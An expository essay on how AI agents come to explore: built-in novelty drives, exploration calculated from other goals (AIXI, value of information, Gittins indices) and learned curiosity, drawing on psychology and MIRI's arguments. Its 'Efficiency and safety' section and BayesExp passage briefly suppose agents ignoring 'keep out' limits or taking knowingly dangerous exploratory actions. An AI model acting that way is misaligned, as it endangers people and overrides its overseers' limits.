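# Built-in novelty-seeking versus learned curiosity in designs for artificial general intelligence

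## Three ways a machine can come to explore

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person can. No designer can tell such a machine in advance everything it will need to know, so it has to learn much of it by exploring, for example by trying a tool, opening a file or entering a room. People and animals often explore out of curiosity, and researchers have tried since the 1970s to give machines something similar. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) lists among the early attempts AM, a 1976 program by Douglas Lenat that directed its search with rules of thumb about what is interesting. It also lists two proposals from 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber's methods for artificial curiosity and Richard Sutton's "exploration bonus".

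A designer has three broad options. The first is a built-in drive, a term in the machine's objective that makes it seek novelty or information whether or not this serves another goal. The second is calculated exploration, in which the objective has no such term and the machine seeks information when it works out that the information will help its other goals. The third is learned curiosity, a tendency to explore that develops while the machine is trained on other goals, without any separate reward for exploration.

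### Agents, rewards and the cost of finding out

Most work on machine curiosity uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program that learns is the agent, and everything it deals with is the environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward signal. A rule that links states to actions is a policy. The agent adjusts its policy so as to raise its expected return, which is the total reward it can expect from now on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

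return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later counts for a little over a third as much. Many agents store Q-values in a table or compute them with a neural network, where Q(s, a) is the agent's current estimate of the return from taking action a in state s.

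These estimates come from experience. Suppose a delivery robot knows a corridor that takes it to the mail room in ten minutes. Another corridor might take five minutes or thirty. The robot exploits what it knows if it keeps to the first corridor, and explores if it tries the second. A robot that always picks the action with the best current estimate may never try the second corridor, and so never learn that it is faster. But exploring takes time, and it can save time overall only if enough deliveries remain on which to use the shortcut.

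The score for deliveries is the task reward, which many papers call extrinsic reward. It measures what the designer wants done. An intrinsic reward is separate from the task, and the agent receives it for its own experience, such as encountering something new. An intrinsic reward added to the task reward to encourage exploration is called an exploration bonus.

Extrinsic and intrinsic rewards can't be told apart by whether they come from outside or inside the agent, as Barto, Singh and Lewis explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*. An animal's brain produces all of its reward signals, including the one for food, which depends on how full the animal is as well as on the food. A curiosity signal depends on outside events as well as on what the animal could predict. Barto concludes that the two kinds of reward lie on a continuum, because eating contributes directly to survival and reproduction,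 while play contributes through a longer and less certain chain of causes.

For artificial agents, a more practical marker is whether the reward changes as the agent gains experience. *Merits of Curiosity*, a 2025 simulation study by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, contrasts fixed external rewards with internal ones that change in this way. An agent might earn the same reward for every parcel it delivers, while its reward for the novelty of a room shrinks with each visit. The marker does not catch every case, since a designer could also give an agent a constant reward for handling objects, but it catches most of what is called machine curiosity.

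### One door, three explanations

If the delivery robot opens an unmarked door, looks inside and moves on, an observer cannot tell from this act alone which kind of explorer it is.

If the robot has a built-in drive, its objective has two parts:

total reward = task reward + β × novelty reward

The weight β sets how much novelty counts relative to parcels. The robot opens the door because an unseen room earns novelty reward, and the reward would be the same even if the room could not affect any delivery. Philosophers would call novelty a final goal here, one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

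Under calculated exploration, the robot's only objective is to deliver parcels. Its model of the building assigns some probability to a shortcut behind the door, and the robot estimates that looking will, on average, save more time on later deliveries than the few seconds it takes. That expected gain is the value of information. Knowing what is behind the door is an instrumental goal, which the robot pursues only because it serves another goal.

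A robot with learned curiosity is also trained only to deliver parcels. Across thousands of simulated buildings, policies that looked behind unmarked doors early on tended to deliver more, so training strengthened whatever made them look. Meta-reinforcement learning is this kind of training over many tasks, in which an agent learns how to learn a new task, including how to explore it. The finished robot opens this door because of that training. It may have learned a habit, a way of estimating when a look is worthwhile, or something closer to a liking for new rooms. The definition covers all of these because it depends only on where the tendency came from.

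The three robots can behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose the robot is making the last delivery before the building closes for good, and it already knows the way. The calculating robot passes the door because it has nothing to gain from looking. The robot with the built-in drive opens it if β is large enough to outweigh the delay. The third robot may have learned in training to stop looking near the end if some of the simulated buildings also closed. Otherwise, it may well open the door.

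Planning is not enough to make exploration calculated either, because the term is used here only for exploration that gathers information as a means to some other goal. The agents of Gruaz and colleagues build a model of their environment and use it to estimate how much intrinsic reward each action will bring now and later, so they can cross several familiar places to reach a new one. They make these calculations to get more of what their built-in drive rewards.

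A single agent could combine all three, with an exploration bonus, a planner that weighs the usefulness of information, and habits left over from training.

### Cases that test the definitions

The simplest way to make an agent explore is to have it act at random now and then. The agent of Barto and colleagues uses the ε-greedy rule, taking a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value. The designer has built in exploration but no drive to explore, because the objective contains no term for novelty. The same is true of the softmax rule in the simulations of Gruaz and colleagues, which makes actions with higher Q-values more probable but leaves every action some chance. Their agents do have a drive, but it lies in the reward, not in this rule. Random choice is also undirected. With ε at 0.1 and six possible actions, the chance that random choice alone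 produces five particular actions in a row is about one in 780 million.

A harder case is optimism about untried options. Suppose the designer starts every Q-value at 10, far above anything the environment pays. The agent tries an action, receives nothing, and lowers its estimate for that action to 5. The untried actions still stand at 10, so it tries one of those next. It will work through all of them without a single random choice. This agent pursues task reward only; it has an inflated idea of where task reward lies. The designer has written the exploration into its starting beliefs and left the objective alone, so this too is built-in exploration without a drive. It is not quite calculated exploration, because the agent never asks what a trial would teach it. (The agent of Barto and colleagues has no such push, since its Q-values start at random between −0.001 and 0.001.)

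The classification changes if the designer gets the same effect with an exploration bonus, which adds points to the reward for actions the agent has rarely tried. Barto counts this bonus as a form of intrinsic reward, so the agent has a built-in drive. The two agents may behave almost identically for a long time, but the optimistic agent gets less reward from an empty room than it expected, whereas the agent with the bonus is rewarded for the visit itself.

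In the last case, the bonus comes from an automated search rather than from a person. Barto and colleagues had a program test 54,000 reward functions on simulated agents that had to find food in boxes, and rank each function by how much the agents ate. Some of these functions could reward an agent for the state of the boxes, whether or not it had eaten. If such a search settles on a function that rewards playing with boxes, the resulting curiosity is learned through the search but built into the agent, which has the reward function from the start and does not acquire it from experience. The definition depends on whether the objective contains a separate term for exploration while the agent learns, and here it does, even though a search produced that term.

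### The dispute over drives in psychology

Psychologists argued over much the same distinction in animals decades earlier. In Clark Hull's drive theory, developed in the 1940s and early 1950s, primary drives such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain motivate behavior. Anything that reduces a drive is rewarding, and a neutral thing that regularly comes before such a reward becomes rewarding too, a process Hull's followers call secondary reinforcement. On this view, an animal explores because exploring has led to food or safety in the past, so its curiosity closely resembles learned curiosity in a machine.

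The opposite view was older. Robert Woodworth wrote in 1918 that exploration is innate in animals (recounted in Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019). By the 1950s, laboratory animals had been seen exploring more than the original list of drives could easily explain. In *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)*, Hebb (1955) described two ways his colleagues responded. One was to add drives to explore, to manipulate and to be active. The other was to say that animals learn such drives by association with the primary ones.

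The best-known experiments came from Robert Butler and Harry Harlow at the University of Wisconsin. Brown's 1961 textbook, *The Motivation of Behavior*, describes the design. The experimenters put one monkey at a time into a dimly lit box with opaque walls and two small doors, one yellow and one blue. The blue door was always unlocked. A monkey that pushed it open could look out at the laboratory for about 30 seconds, and this was the only apparent reward. The monkeys learned to open the blue door and ignore the yellow one, and most kept opening it for many hours. In a later experiment, Butler found that they opened the door more often the longer they had gone without anything to look at. According to a caption in Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, a toy train was a stronger incentive than a bowl of fruit, which is evidence against hunger as the explanation.

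Harlow took the results as evidence of a drive to explore the visual world. Brown objected that if psychologists infer the drive from an animal's exploring, they cannot then use it to explain the exploring. Harlow also held that outside sights arouse the drive, but Brown noted that a monkey cannot see the laboratory until it has opened the door, so the sight cannot be what makes it start pushing. Brown suggested that being shut in a dim box might make a monkey mildly anxious, and that a glimpse of familiar surroundings might relieve the anxiety. As support, he pointed out that monkeys did not learn to open a door when the view was a large dog.

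On the other side, Barto summarizes two arguments against the idea that curiosity derives from drives such as hunger. First, children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect exploring with food. Second, a secondary reward weakens unless the primary reward keeps following it, but the chance to explore stays rewarding even when no primary reward follows.

These arguments count fairly well against a learned origin, but they do not really answer Brown's main complaint, which was that nobody had shown a special drive aimed at novelty, as opposed to boredom, relief from confinement or a general need to move. The evidence for such a drive was mixed at the time. Brown cites one experiment in which novelty still rewarded animals after the experimenters had ruled out extra space as the cause, but the effect vanished when the animals were hungry. Barto mentions findings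 that hungry rats will, under certain conditions, explore rather than eat. Hebb accepted that something like an exploratory drive was necessary, and described it as a tendency to seek varied stimulation, but he warned against multiplying drives beyond reason.

Designers of machines avoid part of this problem because they can check whether the objective contains a term for novelty, without having to infer a built-in drive from behavior. With learned curiosity, they face the same difficulty as Brown, because the objective contains no such term and a trained agent that keeps opening doors may do so for any of several reasons.

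### Efficiency and safety

The choice among the three options raises two questions that are easily confused. The first, about efficiency, is which kind of agent best does what its designer wants with a given amount of computation, memory and experience. Performance has to be measured on the task rather than by the agent's own total reward, because an agent can collect a lot of novelty reward without delivering any parcels. This question matters most for a bounded agent, one with limits on how much it can compute, remember, plan or try. Such an agent may be unable to work out the value of every possible observation, and a crude drive could be a substitute that needs less computation. The answer may also vary between environments, since Gruaz and colleagues found that how well each intrinsic reward performed depended heavily on the structure of the environment.

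The other safety question is what the agent will do when exploring conflicts with something people care about, and whether they can make it stop. An efficient drive can still be dangerous. Gruaz and colleagues note that curiosity in people and animals sometimes overrides the need for safety or food; in one experiment, adults risked an electric shock to learn how a magic trick worked. A machine with a final goal of novelty could similarly put novelty ahead of people's safety. Leaving the drive out does not remove the danger, because a calculating agent will also open a door marked "keep out" if it expects the information to be useful enough and nothing in its goals counts against it. Unlike learned curiosity, a built-in drive has a weight, β, that the designer can lower or set to zero before further training, although habits the agent has already formed may persist.

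## Exploration calculated from ordinary goals

One argument holds that an ideal agent needs no curiosity. When it compares actions, it already counts how much the information gained from each would help with its existing goals, so it explores exactly as much as is worthwhile. A reward for novelty could only make it explore too much or too little.

### What one look is worth

An agent plays one of two slot machines each round for T rounds and wants to win as much money as possible. Machine A pays 0.5 every round. Machine B is either good, paying 1 every round, or a dud, paying nothing. The agent puts the probability that Machine B is good at 0.2.

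B pays only 0.2 on average in the first round, so an agent that looks one round ahead always plays A. But one pull shows which kind of machine B is, so the agent can try B once, stay if it pays, and otherwise switch to A. This plan averages 0.2 in the first round and 0.6 in each later round, since the agent then gets 1 with probability 0.2 and 0.5 with probability 0.8.

try B first: 0.2 + 0.6(T − 1) = 0.6T − 0.4

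play A throughout: 0.5T

Trying B is therefore better only when T exceeds 4. The two plans tie at 2 with four rounds, and with a hundred rounds trying B yields 59.6, compared with 50 for the other plan.

Trying B lowers the expected reward by 0.3 in the first round, because the agent gives up 0.5 for an average of 0.2. It raises the expected reward by 0.1 in every later round, because there is a 0.2 chance that B turns out to give 0.5 more than A. The total gain over the later rounds, 0.1(T − 1), is the value of information. It would be zero if A also gave a reward of 1, because no result could then change what the agent does next. Each round of delay loses 0.1 of expected reward, so an agent that is going to try B should do so immediately, and after one pull it has nothing left to learn about B.

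If the game has no fixed end and the agent discounts later rewards, the discount factor γ replaces T. Trying B is worthwhile when γ is above 0.75. In both versions, the agent's objective contains no term for novelty.

### Planning over future beliefs

A single trial rarely resolves all of an agent's uncertainty. The general method for planning under such uncertainty is Bayes-adaptive planning, which *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) traces to work by Bellman and Kalaba in 1959. The agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be, and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation. Unusually, the planner treats its own knowledge as part of the state of the world, so a state consists of the agent's physical situation and everything it has observed so far.

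The two slot machines give three states of knowledge: B is untested, known to be good, or known to be a dud. Pulling B when it is untested leads to "known to be good" with probability 0.2 and to "known to be a dud" with probability 0.8. The planner can therefore treat learning as a chance event with known probabilities and work backward from the last round, as in any other problem. The best plan in this enlarged problem is also the best way to explore, given the prior.

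Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on an edible weed. A neighboring bush has a one-in-ten chance of offering better food, but crawling there takes energy. A caterpillar that cares enough about the future checks the bush, because it can stay if it finds food and otherwise return to the weed for good. A caterpillar that discounts the future heavily eats the weed and never finds out whether the bush is better. Both act optimally, so optimal exploration does not guarantee that an agent discovers the best option available.

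They also give an exact definition of the value of the information an agent has gathered:

value of information = V(situation, what it has observed) − V(situation, nothing observed)

Here V is an optimal planner's expected return. An agent that watches television may make many new observations, but their value is zero if none of them can raise its return. An empty section of a maze has positive value because seeing it leaves less of the maze to search. A drive that rewarded new sights could easily rank the television above the empty section.

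The planner also has to consider what it could do after its next observation. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example in which an agent has an open box with a prize of 10. It can pay 1 to open either of two closed boxes, and at the end it keeps one prize. The first closed box holds 14 with probability 1/2 and the second holds 18 with probability 1/5; otherwise they hold nothing. If the agent could open only one more box, it should choose the first, for an expected gain of 1 against 0.6. But it can open the other box if the first one it opens is empty. With that option, it should start with the second box, for an expected total of 11.4 against 11.3.

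The difference is small here, but with other sets of boxes, an agent that values each look as if it were the last can do arbitrarily worse than the best plan. So the claim that a good planner explores exactly as much as is worthwhile holds only for a planner that considers every later chance to learn.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter took this idea to its limit in 2000 with AIXI, an ideal agent that exists only as a mathematical definition. Its prior covers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to simpler ones. Each policy then has a score:

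score of a policy = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(ν)

The sum runs over all environments ν. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates ν, and V(ν) is the policy's expected return in ν. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's therefore has about a thousandth of the prior weight. AIXI is the policy with the highest score, so by definition no curious agent can achieve a higher average return under this prior.

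*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, explains how AIXI balances exploring against exploiting without any special mechanism. At first AIXI is very uncertain about its environment, and it values actions that reduce this uncertainty because they raise the reward it can expect later. It values exploration only when it expects it to be useful, whereas a novelty bonus rewards exploration whether or not it is useful. AIXI stops exploring when it is certain enough about its environment.

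AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it. It matters to the debate as a proof of concept that an agent whose only objective is reward can have very general abilities and explore for good reasons.

### The argument that curiosity is dispensable

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligent AI, uses this idea to answer a common hope that any very intelligent machine will love novelty and discovery, and so share at least one thing that humans value. In his post *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, he distinguishes curiosity as something people value for its own sake, as a drive that evolution produced, and as a set of useful behaviors, such as noticing a surprise and studying it until it makes sense. He grants that a capable AI will probably need the behaviors, but argues that this does not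 mean it will care about discovery as an end in itself.

MIRI develops the case further in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares. The argument has five premises:

1. Whatever an agent wants, it will do better if it investigates things it does not understand.
2. Delight in discovery is one way to produce that behavior. Another is to estimate what an answer would be worth and compare this with the cost of getting it.
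3. The estimate can cover discoveries whose benefits nobody could have foreseen.
4. Estimating is more efficient than having a drive, because it does not get distracted by things like useless puzzle games.
5. An agent that already makes the estimate has no reason, given its present goals, to start enjoying discovery as well.

MIRI concludes that a superintelligence that starts without a love of discovery will not acquire one.

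The slot machine example establishes the second premise, at least for simple cases. The third is more difficult, and MIRI tests it with the example of an odd-looking patch of dirt. A person with no particular reason to think the patch important might dig there out of curiosity and find buried treasure. It seems that an agent could not have calculated that digging was worthwhile, since it had no idea what was there. MIRI answers that people's sense of which oddities are worth investigating comes from cases in which investigating proved useful. An agent could study those cases, form the general concept of information that turns out to be useful for reasons nobody foresaw, and adopt a policy, such as always investigating a strange squawk in the bathroom but investigating discolored ground only when that takes little effort.

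Suppose an agent has found that one odd patch in a thousand hides something worth 100 hours of work. An average patch is then worth six minutes, so the agent should dig if digging takes five, even if it can't imagine what it might find. If the next few thousand patches contain nothing, the estimate falls and the agent stops digging.

This is a good answer, but it depends on having a record of similar cases. The record MIRI has in mind is human history, and curious people produced much of it. An AI that has learned from human writing can use their results without sharing their motives. An agent that starts with no such record would have to get its first estimates from its prior or from some tendency to explore before it knows whether exploring is useful.

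For the last premise, MIRI compares curiosity to opening car doors. People open car doors to drive somewhere, and nobody wishes for a pill that would make opening them delightful. The pill would not improve anyone's shopping trips, and it might lead someone to stand in a parking lot opening and closing a door. An agent that investigates things for the sake of its other goals would likewise not want a pill that made investigating delightful.

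MIRI gives an example about boredom. Imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake, commands a billion galaxies, and can't work out the ideal recipe in advance. It might spend a million years and one whole galaxy trying every plausible kind, never the same one twice. When the expected gain from trying another recipe becomes negligible, it switches all at once to the best one found and makes nothing else until the end of time. This is the slot machine problem with a very large T. The search uses a billionth of the agent's resources and improves how it uses the rest. The agent never values variety for its own sake, though an observer might well think so during the search.

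The example counts against the hope MIRI was responding to, because an agent can explore on an enormous scale and still end up in a state that people would find worthless. It does not show that real AIs will be like this, and MIRI does not claim that it does. If Anyone Builds It calls pure calculation the most likely outcome for a superintelligence, but allows that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, and that an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop exploratory instincts.

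The premise about efficiency is the weakest of the five. MIRI supports it mainly by noting how poorly human curiosity fits the modern world. People were long satisfied with the story that Thor throws lightning bolts, and students are often bored by the far more useful mathematics of how lightning works. This shows that one particular drive evolved for a different environment. Whether calculation is better than any drive a designer could write depends on how good the agent's beliefs are and how much computation the calculation takes.

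### When the prior is wrong

Suppose that B is a good machine, but the agent starts out nearly certain that it is a dud. If p is the probability the agent assigns to B being good, trying B is worthwhile only when T exceeds 1/p − 1. That threshold is 4 rounds for p = 0.2, as before, and 999 for p = 0.001. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 never tries B if p is below about 0.0099, so it collects 0.5 a round forever when it could have had 1. More experience with A cannot correct the mistake, because A's payouts are not evidence about B.

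Hutter had hoped that AIXI would escape this kind of trap, and in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* he claimed that it was universally optimal. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), Laurent Orseau showed that the claim fails in one important sense. He proved that AIXI can be suboptimal and extended the result to every fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter explain in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that the key step was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. In some computable environments it stops too soon, and its performance never approaches the best possible, even on average over time. Lattimore and Hutter call this somewhat surprising, because researchers normally assume that Bayesian agents handle exploration in a principled way.

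Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how bad the problem can get. They scale rewards so that the value of any future lies between 0 and 1, and pick an arbitrary policy, such as always playing machine A. They then construct a "dogmatic" prior that puts most of its weight on a world that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy but gives 0 reward forever after the first deviation. Following the policy never produces evidence against such a world, so the agent's belief in it never weakens. With the construction set at a threshold of 0.01, the agent stays about 99% sure that deviating means getting 0 forever. Deviating is then worth at most 0.0099 to it, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, and it can get stuck on one slot machine even if another would give more.

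The prior still gives some weight to every computable environment, as AIXI's definition requires. Only the programming language used to measure simplicity has changed. For an agent that only predicts, a bad choice of language adds a limited number of errors, because its predictions don't affect the data it receives. But an agent that acts influences which data it will see, so it can avoid ever testing a bad belief. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, since its merits depend on the chosen language.

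A defender of calculated exploration can fairly reply that the agent chose correctly given its beliefs. If it had good reason to think B was almost certainly a poor option, trying B would have been a bad bet, even if B turned out to be good. On this view the prior is at fault, and the designer should correct it. A bad prior also does no lasting harm in some settings. Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent does come to act optimally if it looks far enough ahead and can always get from any situation in its environment to any other, so that no mistake is permanent.

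Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for any reasonable way of discounting the future, no agent comes to act optimally in every computable environment, whether or not it has a drive. Their proof uses an environment with two actions, "up", which always gives a reward of 1/2, and "down", which gives none. An agent that comes to act optimally here must eventually stop making long runs of "down". A second environment is identical, except that from then on a long unbroken run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 in every later round. The agent never makes such a run, so it cannot tell the two environments apart and never gets the larger reward. An agent that kept making long runs of "down" would find the larger reward in the second environment but would keep losing reward in the first.

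Under some ways of discounting future rewards, an agent can achieve the weaker goal of doing as well as possible on average over time if it keeps exploring forever at a falling rate. Lattimore and Hutter construct such an agent, which no computer could run, by adding an exploration component to something like AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats that AIXI can fail under a bad prior and likewise recommends additions such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. Thompson sampling, like the ε-greedy rule, adds exploration without adding a drive, so showing that an agent needs extra exploration does not by itself show that it needs a drive.

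Extra exploration is also risky. Leike and Hutter describe an agent called BayesExp that reaches the weaker goal under any universal prior, but to do so it has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The goal is also strange, because an agent that walks into an inescapable trap has nothing better left to do and so counts as optimal from then on. AIXI with a reasonable prior would refuse many of those risks, as most people would want it to.

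The objection weakens MIRI's argument but does not refute it. A superintelligence that had learned from an enormous amount of evidence would probably not hold absurd beliefs about slot machines. But "exactly as much exploration as is worthwhile" can only mean worthwhile according to the agent's own beliefs, so a designer who can't vouch for those beliefs has a reason to want more exploration than the agent would choose.

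### When the calculation is too large

Even with a perfect prior, the agent has to calculate which action is best. If it faces ten slot machines, each of which wins or loses on every pull with unknown odds, its beliefs depend only on how many wins and losses it has seen on each machine, which makes 20 counters. There are about 20 million ways to fill these counters after ten pulls, and C(119,19), or about 5 × 10^21, after 100 pulls. An exact planner has to allow for all of these belief states before its first pull, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 150,000 years.

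Slot machines are also an easy case, because pulling one doesn't move the agent anywhere. When actions change the agent's surroundings, it may have to learn what each action does in each place. According to *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014), finding the exact optimal policy is then intractable even for tiny worlds. The set of possible beliefs can be infinite, and predicting the result of one action requires averaging over every world the agent still thinks possible.

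Approximation makes it more practical to calculate when to explore. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) describes a planner that draws possible worlds at random from its beliefs and simulates the future in each. The paper proves that this method reaches the optimal policy with infinitely many samples, but the proof doesn't establish how well it performs with the number an agent can simulate in practice. Limited computation is also a problem for AIXI. Genewein and colleagues report that algorithms that approximate AIXI improve with more computation but are still impractical. The brute-force versions, they report, need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains.

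There is one well-known escape. In the 1970s John Gittins found that for a certain class of problems the agent can give each machine a single number, now called its Gittins index, and simply play the machine with the highest one. The index is the sure payment per round that would make the agent indifferent between taking that payment forever and trying the machine first. For machine B, with λ as the sure payment, the condition is:

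λ/(1 − γ) = 0.2 + γ(0.2 + 0.8λ)/(1 − γ)

The left side is the value of taking λ forever. The right side is the value of trying B once, then staying with B if it is good and taking λ if it is a dud. The solution is λ = 0.2/(1 − 0.8γ), which is 0.5 when γ is 0.75 (the break-even point found earlier), 0.71 when γ is 0.9 and 0.96 when γ is 0.99. B's expected payment on the first pull is always 0.2, and the rest of the index comes from the chance to learn and then choose. In this special class of problems, the value of information does take the form of a bonus for an untested option, but the agent calculates the bonus from its ordinary goal, and the bonus disappears once the agent knows what B is.

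The savings are very large because the agent can treat each machine as a separate small problem. A single win-or-lose machine has at most 5,151 possible combinations of wins and losses within 100 pulls. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) points out that one table of index values works for any number of machines, which in a clinical trial are the treatments being tested.

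The Gittins index is guaranteed to be optimal only under narrow conditions. Playing one machine must reveal nothing about the others, and a machine must not change while the agent plays another. The usual theorem also requires a game without a fixed end and a constant discount factor. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives a counterexample with only two rounds to play. One machine has an expected payment of 0, and the agent is less uncertain about the other machine's payment. The index favors the better-known machine once its expected payment passes about 0.082, but the optimal plan does so only above about 0.116. The error is small, and the two methods performed almost identically in tests with two machines and short games. Scully and Terenin call the theorem fragile, but find that the index often does well in practice even when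 the theorem's conditions are not met.

A general-purpose agent will rarely meet these conditions. When a delivery robot finds one door unlocked, it learns something about the other doors on the corridor, and going through the door changes where it can go next. Researchers know of no comparable shortcut for such problems.

This difficulty bears directly on MIRI's premise about efficiency. Examining 5 × 10^21 belief states takes a vast amount of computation however intelligent the system is, and a few more machines or pulls would multiply the number again. Even a superintelligence would have to rely on approximations, such as the policy about odd patches of ground. A footnote in *If Anyone Builds It* allows for this, noting that the textbook formula adds up the benefits of specific answers, whereas a mind could use broader generalizations about what tends to prove useful. The argument from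 the ideal agent therefore can't settle whether an approximate estimate or a simple curiosity drive does better for a given amount of computation. One reader who commented on Soares's post agreed that a superintelligence could plan its way to curious behavior, but argued that a system has to become that capable first, and that a curiosity drive is an effective way to improve its models along the way.

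## Why limited computation can justify a separate drive

Because exact planning is rarely possible, a real agent can only roughly estimate what exploring is worth. Its designer could use the available computation to improve that estimate, or could add an exploration bonus to the task reward and let a cruder planner pursue the sum. With the bonus, the agent pursues exploration that its designer does not value for its own sake, but it may earn more task reward as a result.

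### A bonus in place of foresight

The two slot machines from the previous section show how limited computation can keep an agent from exploring. A pays 0.5 every round, while B has a 0.2 chance of being a machine that pays 1 every round and otherwise pays nothing. A planner that considers the whole game tries B once if there are more than four rounds. An agent that can look only one step ahead compares 0.5 from A with an average of 0.2 from B, so it always plays A, however long the game is.

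Now the designer adds a bonus b, which the agent receives the first time it plays B. In the first round, the agent compares two numbers:

play A: 0.5

play B: 0.2 + b

The agent tries B if b is greater than 0.3. After that the bonus is gone and the agent knows what B pays, so it can choose correctly in every later round by looking one step ahead. Over ten rounds its expected total rises from 5.0 to 5.6, as much as a perfect planner would get. These totals leave out the bonus because the designer cares only about the payouts. Without the bonus, the agent would have to plan at least five rounds ahead to do as well.

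In a game of three rounds, the same agent still tries B, and its expected total falls from 1.5 to 1.4. A planner would have calculated that too few rounds remained for trying B to be worthwhile. The bonus lets the agent skip that calculation, but the agent then explores even when doing so lowers its expected total.

Whether the designer should add the bonus therefore depends on which games the agent will play. The bonus gains 0.6 in a ten-round game and loses 0.1 in a three-round game, so adding it raises the average total if more than one game in seven is a ten-round game. The size of the bonus, b, also matters when there are several untested machines like B, each with its own bonus for the first try. If b is between 0.3 and 0.8, the agent tries them until it finds one that pays 1, then stays with it. If b is above 0.8, the agent leaves even that machine to try the ones it has not yet played,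 and gives up 0.8 on average each time.

### The optimal reward problem

In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned this choice into a formal problem, now known as the optimal reward problem. The designer has a measure of success and a set of candidate rewards, any one of which could go into the agent. The best candidate is the one whose agent scores highest on the designer's measure, averaged over the environments the agent might face:

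R* = arg max_R E_M E_h [F(h)]

Here M is an environment drawn at random from those the agent might face, and h is the history of everything an agent with reward R observes and does there. F(h) is the designer's score for that history. Each E is an average, and "arg max_R" picks the R that makes the result largest. In the slot machine example, F adds up the payouts, the environments are the long and short games, and the candidate rewards have different values of b.

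If the task reward is among the candidates, the winner does at least as well as the task reward on this average, though it can do worse in a particular environment, as the bonus does in the three-round game.

An unlimited agent gains nothing from a reward other than the task reward. Any agent amounts to a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. Given the task reward, an unlimited agent finds the rule with the highest expected score, so a different reward could not lead it to a better one. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) conjecture this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. The argument requires an agent that can find the best rule for the environments it will actually face, so AIXI with a bad prior would not qualify, despite its infinite computing power.

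A bounded agent can find only some of the rules, and its reward influences which one it ends up with. The agent that looks one step ahead can follow the rule "try B once, then keep whichever machine pays more", because following it takes no foresight, but the payouts alone never lead it to that rule.

The same reasoning may explain why evolution gave animals so many different desires. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argued that creatures that fully understood the world would be fittest if they cared only about how many descendants they had. Creatures without that understanding do better if they also value intermediate things such as food and sex.

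A theorem supports the case for novelty bonuses in particular. Sorg and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Kolter and Ng, who studied an agent that receives extra reward in inverse proportion to how often it has tried an action in a given state. Such an agent catches up with an ideal Bayesian planner in polynomial time, so the time it needs does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Keeping these counts is far easier than planning over every possible belief, but the agent may perform poorly until it has caught up.

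### What the searches found

The search over 54,000 reward functions mentioned earlier was one test of this framework. The simulated agents lived in a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes that could contain food. An agent had to open a closed box and eat at the next step, before the food escaped. It learned by trial and error, and its life was generally too short to settle on the best policy.

In the harsher version of the experiment, the boxes held no food for the first half of an agent's 20,000-step life, so nothing it did in that half could raise its score. The best reward function still encouraged agents to open boxes. It normally gave a hungry agent −0.05 at each step, but only −0.01 while a box was half open. Agents with this reward practiced finding and opening boxes during the first half, so they were ready to get the food when it appeared.

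They ate more over their whole lives than agents with the best reward based only on eating. They also learned to run back and forth between the boxes, whereas the other agents mostly stayed beside one box and waited for it to close. The comparison was fairly demanding because the best eating-only reward made hunger slightly unpleasant, which left those agents optimistic about untried actions. Some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents did not stop to eat.

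Singh and colleagues also tested an agent with a poor memory, a bird that searches three dead-end corridors for a worm. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird notices a worm only when it is on the same square, and it cannot remember which corridors it has checked. It can plan any number of steps ahead, but its model of the world predicts what happens next from the current observation alone.

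With a reward only for eating, the bird ate about one worm in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 60. The planning bird usually got stuck because its model kept predicting food in places where it had eaten before. The search found that the best reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and a weight of 0.989 to a term for recency:

recency term = 1 − 1/c

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this place. The term is 0 for an action the bird has just repeated and 0.99 for one it last took 100 steps ago. Birds with this reward ate 409 worms on average, nearly seven times as many as the random ones.

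This drive never fades for good, because c starts to grow again as soon as the bird goes elsewhere. The bird has to explore all its life because the worms keep moving, whereas in the slot machine example exploration should stop after one try. A bonus that disappeared with experience would eventually leave the bird stuck again.

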